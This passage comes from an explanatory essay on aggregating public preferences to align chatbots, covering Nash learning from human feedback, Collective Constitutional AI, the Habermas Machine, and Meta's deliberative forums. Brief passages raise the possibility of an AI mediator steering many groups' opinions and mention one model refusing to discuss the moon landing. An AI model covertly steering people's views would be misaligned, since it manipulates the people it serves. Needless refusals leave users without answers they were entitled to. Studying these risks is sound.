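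The joke about religion is a lopsided case. It wins 52% of choices, so the sign estimator would also rank it above the plain answer, even though the average person is better off without it. The method corrects the extra weight that standard training gives to people who are unsure, but it can't recover how strongly people feel when their choices don't show it.

Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a head-to-head vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. This is because the chosen mixture at least ties with the mixture that is best for people on average. Votes can understate strong preferences only to a limited degree, so a tie limits how much worse the chosen mixture can be. But this method would also favour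 the joke, because with two answers the head-to-head winner is the one people choose more often.

### Different answers for different groups

Each of these rules produces a single policy for everybody. If half of people want a short summary and half want a long one, any single policy will disappoint some of them, even if the sample is good. A chatbot that has access to each reader's preference can give both groups what they want.

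*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to do this. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they can overlap, so one person might count as both a nurse and a French speaker. The trained policy takes the user's group memberships as input. With enough data, it achieves the best distortion that any method can guarantee, for every listed group at once. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1.

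One test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. For the group the method served worst, the average distortion was 1.08, meaning that the best single choice for that group would have given its members 8% more benefit than they got. When everyone got the same mixture, the average distortion was 1.28, or 28% more benefit. Coffee suits the method because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's.

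To reach the same accuracy for a group that makes up 2% of the population as for one that makes up 20%, a developer needs about ten times as many comparisons in total. The method can't help a group that the developer didn't list, and it has no benefit when group membership is a poor predictor of what people want. Brodkey and colleagues measure only how much users benefit from their own answers. A landlord may be happier with an intimidating letter, but the tenant who receives it has no say in which group's answer the chatbot gives.

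## Does deliberation produce better values to learn from?

A representative sample can show how many people prefer an answer, but some of them may have had no opinion until someone asked. Deliberative groups discuss a question before answering it, in the hope that their answers will be more settled.

### Ratings without a settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange were at least 15 points apart. In 25 cases, the researchers judged the exchange too bland for anyone to have a real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. Someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at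 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive the next time.

Wording also affected people's judgments. PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, includes three pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning. People's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

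Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the less consistent raters moved average ratings by over 13 points and, in simulated panels of five raters, reversed 18.6% of the majority's verdicts on harm. Their detailed results show, however, that 13 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the average by only about half as much.

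The measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It counts a wide spread of scores within a theme such as privacy as inconsistency, but a careful rater may have good reason to score mild and serious requests differently. Still, the more consistent raters saw more harm on average, so the inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. Age, education and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so reweighting the sample by these traits wouldn't remove the problem.

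Discussion might help with the role model or the reactor by raising points that people missed, but it won't give anyone a real preference about "Hi there!". It could also replace one passing influence with another, such as the organiser's choice of words. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about, and that "AI should be honest" might get a different level of support than "AI should not deceive users".

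### Voting on one another's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, trained a language model on rules that members of the public helped write. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

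Participants used Polis, a website for large consultations, to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add their own. They couldn't reply to one another, so the exercise was more like a poll than a discussion, though respondents wrote some of the questions. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone's views changed.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

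group-aware consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

They kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, a cut-off that gave the public's constitution as many ideas as Anthropic's own. Suppose everyone in the larger group and 62% of the smaller one accept a statement. It would score 0.62 and be excluded, although about 87% of all participants accept it. A statement that 86% of each group accept would score 0.74 and be kept.

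*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. It is stricter than majority rule for the two groups, because either can block a statement. But a small minority can do so only if its votes are distinctive enough for Polis to treat it as a group. People with a rare illness, for example, probably vote like everyone else on most statements, so Polis may not group them separately.

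The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with no other differences between them. The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

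Its answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model's, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. That isn't necessarily a failure, since people can want a chatbot to be impartial without wanting it to share their politics.

The tests didn't directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained in this way follows any particular principle. The participants also didn't decide what the chatbot should do when two principles conflict, which the researchers left to the model.

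### Finding a statement that a group can accept

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), people in Britain discussed public policy through an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group, usually of five people, privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predictions as votes to choose which statements to show. The members ranked those statements, criticised the winner and then ranked revised versions. Each question took about 15 minutes, and the members never spoke to one another.

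In 75 groups, the researchers made one person the mediator and offered them a bonus for statements the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals.

To measure agreement, the researchers subtracted the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so an 80–20 split counted as 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous views rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change in other groups, where people only read and rated one another's opinions. The improvement may come from mediation in general rather than from AI, because views also converged when the human mediator's statement won.

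The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, also recruited 200 people by a lottery designed to match the British population. They used the machine in three weekly sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, although the evidence was weak for three of those five. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't move. These participants heard no expert testimony, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform its users.

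The researchers trained the mediator on participants' reactions to its statements, but didn't train a chatbot on the conclusions the groups reached. A familiar weakness of training for approval is that a group may accept a statement with very little content. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that very large groups might end up with short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten and then merging the groups' statements in stages, so that participants can inspect each step.

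Agreement may also be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think discussion should be steered towards consensus. The machine's designers reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement could help a chatbot explain the debate about prisons. It would be less useful for deciding whether the chatbot should write an insulting joke, because the chatbot must either write it or refuse.

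### Talking it over with experts

In a deliberative poll, people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Meta sponsored one about chatbots in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend considering 38 proposals, on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human, discuss offensive subjects or act as romantic partners.

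Some opinions moved in the industry's favour. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States. But in both countries, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases from their training data also rose by more than 11 points. People who hadn't used chatbots were generally more cautious than users at first, for instance about letting a chatbot be offensive, but the gap had generally narrowed after the discussions.

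Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* describes a follow-up in October 2024 on personalisation and AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. A November 2025 forum on agents involved 503 people in the United States and India and six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them.

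An answer such as "yes, if I approve the payment first" is more useful to a developer than a thumbs-up for one agent's behaviour. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but names no model or product that changed because of them.

### Deciding which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to collect something more specific than principles. They used Prolific to recruit a sample of 500 Americans matched to the population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when answering.

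The interviewer tried to get past slogans to the values behind them. Someone who started with a religious rule might end up wanting to help the girl find people with more life experience, while someone who started with "pro-choice" might end up wanting to help her decide without pressure. A chatbot could act on both values. The system recorded each value on a card, which participants could edit.

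GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which someone moved from one person's value to another's. Participants judged whether the character had become wiser, and if most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages. An arrow from a highly ranked value raises a value's rank more than an arrow from a value with little support.

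Participants liked the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, although the study didn't compare participants' opinions before and after. They also rated the process more highly than similar samples rated two Polis exercises, but the same researchers ran all three.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to present each change of values as a plausible gain in wisdom, so a participant who agreed may have been responding to the storytelling, a risk the paper acknowledges. Showing half the participants a story in which the character moves in the opposite direction would give some idea of how much the storytelling influenced them.

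When participants chose wise values for their request, they picked cards written for other requests about as often (38.3% of the time) as cards written for their own (38.2%). The researchers conclude that the values apply to new situations. But the result could also mean that the cards are too general to give much guidance in any particular situation, which would weaken the claim that they are more precise than a constitution.

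| Experiment | Participants | Discussion | Measured change in views | Chatbot trained on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans familiar with generative AI | None | Not measured | Yes, a research model |
| Habermas Machine | Mostly online volunteers in Britain, plus an assembly of 200 chosen by lottery | Only through an AI mediator | Agreement rose by about 8 points | No |
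| Meta and Stanford's 2023 poll | 1,545 people from survey panels in four countries | By video, with experts | Views of AI became more positive, among other changes | None reported |
| Moral graph | 500 Americans recruited online | Only with an AI interviewer | Not measured | No, left to future work |

None of these experiments trained one model on people's quick ratings and another on the same people's judgements after discussion. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether deliberation gives an AI system better values to learn from.

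### Influence on deployed chatbots

Little of this work has had a documented effect on a chatbot in public use. Anthropic added one principle, on respect for disability rights, from the Collective Constitutional AI project, according to its 2024 model card for Claude 3. OpenAI changed its Model Spec after a public survey, but that survey involved no discussion.

In 2023, OpenAI also funded ten teams, including the one behind the moral graph, to design ways for the public to influence AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) review that programme, find that the projects shared several unspoken assumptions, and encourage other forms of participation, perhaps organised from outside the technology industry.

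### Deliberation compared with users' feedback

Deliberation is much slower than clicking. Putting the roughly 161,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF through the Habermas Machine would take about 200,000 person-hours, assuming a group of five spends 15 minutes on each. Cursor's whole update cycle takes about five hours. Traditional consultation can be slower still. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper describes how patients, doctors and others reformed the American system for allocating donated kidneys. The reform won wide praise but took 20 years.

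AI can speed up the mediator's work, but *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but people may learn nothing from arguments that only their representatives hear.

Deliberation also covers fewer questions. The 2023 forum considered 38 proposals and the moral graph used three requests, while users ask about almost anything. Deliberative groups are therefore better suited to general principles than to individual answers. Someone still has to apply those principles, which can be vague. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the public's constitution for rules such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Users' feedback better shows whether a particular explanation of algebra made sense.

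Like other invited samples, deliberative groups are hard to flood with fake accounts. An attacker would do better to influence the briefing papers, the moderators or the AI mediator, each of which can affect every participant. Members can also behave strategically. In the Habermas Machine's groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after criticism. The added weight protects sincere dissenters, but it may also reward people who exaggerate their objections.

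Deliberation has a stronger claim to legitimacy on contested questions, because participants hear opposing arguments and the public can examine the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that a written constitution is easier for people to understand and debate than the choices of paid raters. But Meta calls its forum a "public consultation", which leaves the decision with the company, so in Coyne's terms the participants had no authority.

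### Who sets the agenda and who does the talking?

Organisers can influence the result before deliberation begins. For the Collective Constitutional AI project, researchers wrote the 21 statements that started the voting. They also removed some of the participants' suggestions, including one that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. An AI agent that can send email could make such a report, so the same deletion today would remove a real question about values. Meta's forum covered how chatbots should behave, but not whether companies should offer them.

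There are partial remedies. Polis let participants add statements. In Meta's forum, participants chose what to ask the experts, and an advisory committee checked the briefing material. None of this lets participants replace the agenda, so a public body or an independent organisation would be a better choice than the developer to set it.

The influence of confident speakers is easier to control. At Meta's forum, software managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was uncivil. The Habermas Machine avoids the problem by having everyone write in private, but this may favour people who write well. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that the machine's reward model may be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English.

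Keeping people apart also has a drawback. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion. Tessler and colleagues accept that trust and empathy may suffer when people never meet, but say it is unclear whether a good proposal needs either. A developer that only wants a rule for chatbots may not need them, but neighbours who have to live with a decision probably do.

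### Can an AI mediator steer the group?

An AI mediator that writes a group's conclusions could push many groups in the same direction. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested for this in their assembly of 200 people. They found no statistically significant link between the lean of the mediator's statements and the direction opinions moved. But the test covered only about 125 group discussions and the estimated link was positive, so it could have missed a modest effect. The test also doesn't show what a deliberately biased mediator could do.

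Human mediators can also steer a group, and independent judges thought their statements were more likely than the machine's to express the writer's own opinion. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, found that an AI assistant could improve political conversations without changing anyone's position on policy. Their assistant only suggested how to phrase messages, and people were free to ignore it, which is a more limited role than drafting the group's conclusion.

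The risk would be lower if people could see and correct what the system predicts about them, or if a human mediator edited the AI's drafts. An organiser could also run some groups with a different AI model or with no AI. If groups moved towards a model's views only when they used that model, the organiser would have good reason to distrust it.

### Who accepts the invitation?

YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels for Meta's 2023 forum. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 (9% of those interviewed) did. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by traits such as age, gender and education, and conclude that the findings apply to each country's general population.

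That conclusion is too strong. Like PRISM, the forum heavily over-represented chatbot users, and 60% of its American participants had used one beforehand. The forum also had a control group of 1,108 people who completed both surveys without joining the discussions, but the organisers drew this group from people who had expressed interest in taking part. Comparing the two groups can help show what the discussions changed, but not how volunteers differ from people who wouldn't volunteer.

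Organisers can reduce the difference by paying participants, providing childcare and using a lottery that favours under-represented groups. They can also ask everyone they contact a few of the forum's questions, including those who decline, and compare the answers. Even a 9% participation rate is much higher than the share of an AI system's answers that users usually rate, and organisers know whom they invited.

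### When participants stop resembling the public

People who are typical of the public when they join a forum may not stay that way. During Meta's forum, the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% in the United States and from 62% to 74% in Brazil. By the end, participants had also read briefings and questioned experts, which most people in their countries never will.

When people discuss a question together, their views also stop being independent. If views within groups of m people have a correlation of ρ, n participants provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.2, 200 participants are equivalent to about 111 independent ones. A shift in the same direction across many separate groups, as happened on prisons in the British assembly, is therefore more persuasive than a shift in one large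 meeting.

Supporters of deliberative polls regard the change in participants as the purpose. An ordinary poll can already show what the public thinks, while deliberation is meant to show what people would think if they had good information and time to use it. In Gabriel's terms, it aims to find informed preferences. This is a more modest version of Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating what humanity would want, with the advantage that real people can say what they concluded.

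The defence is strongest when people change their minds because they learned something, such as how an agent could misuse access to a bank account. It is weaker if they changed their minds to fit in with their group or because the briefing left something out. A developer can look for signs of these problems by asking participants for their reasons and checking whether groups given different briefings reach similar conclusions.

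If the deliberative group's considered view still differs from the public's, the developer has to choose between them. It could publish both and explain its choice. Following the group may give people a chatbot with rules they would accept after a weekend of discussion, but most of them will use the chatbot without having had that discussion.
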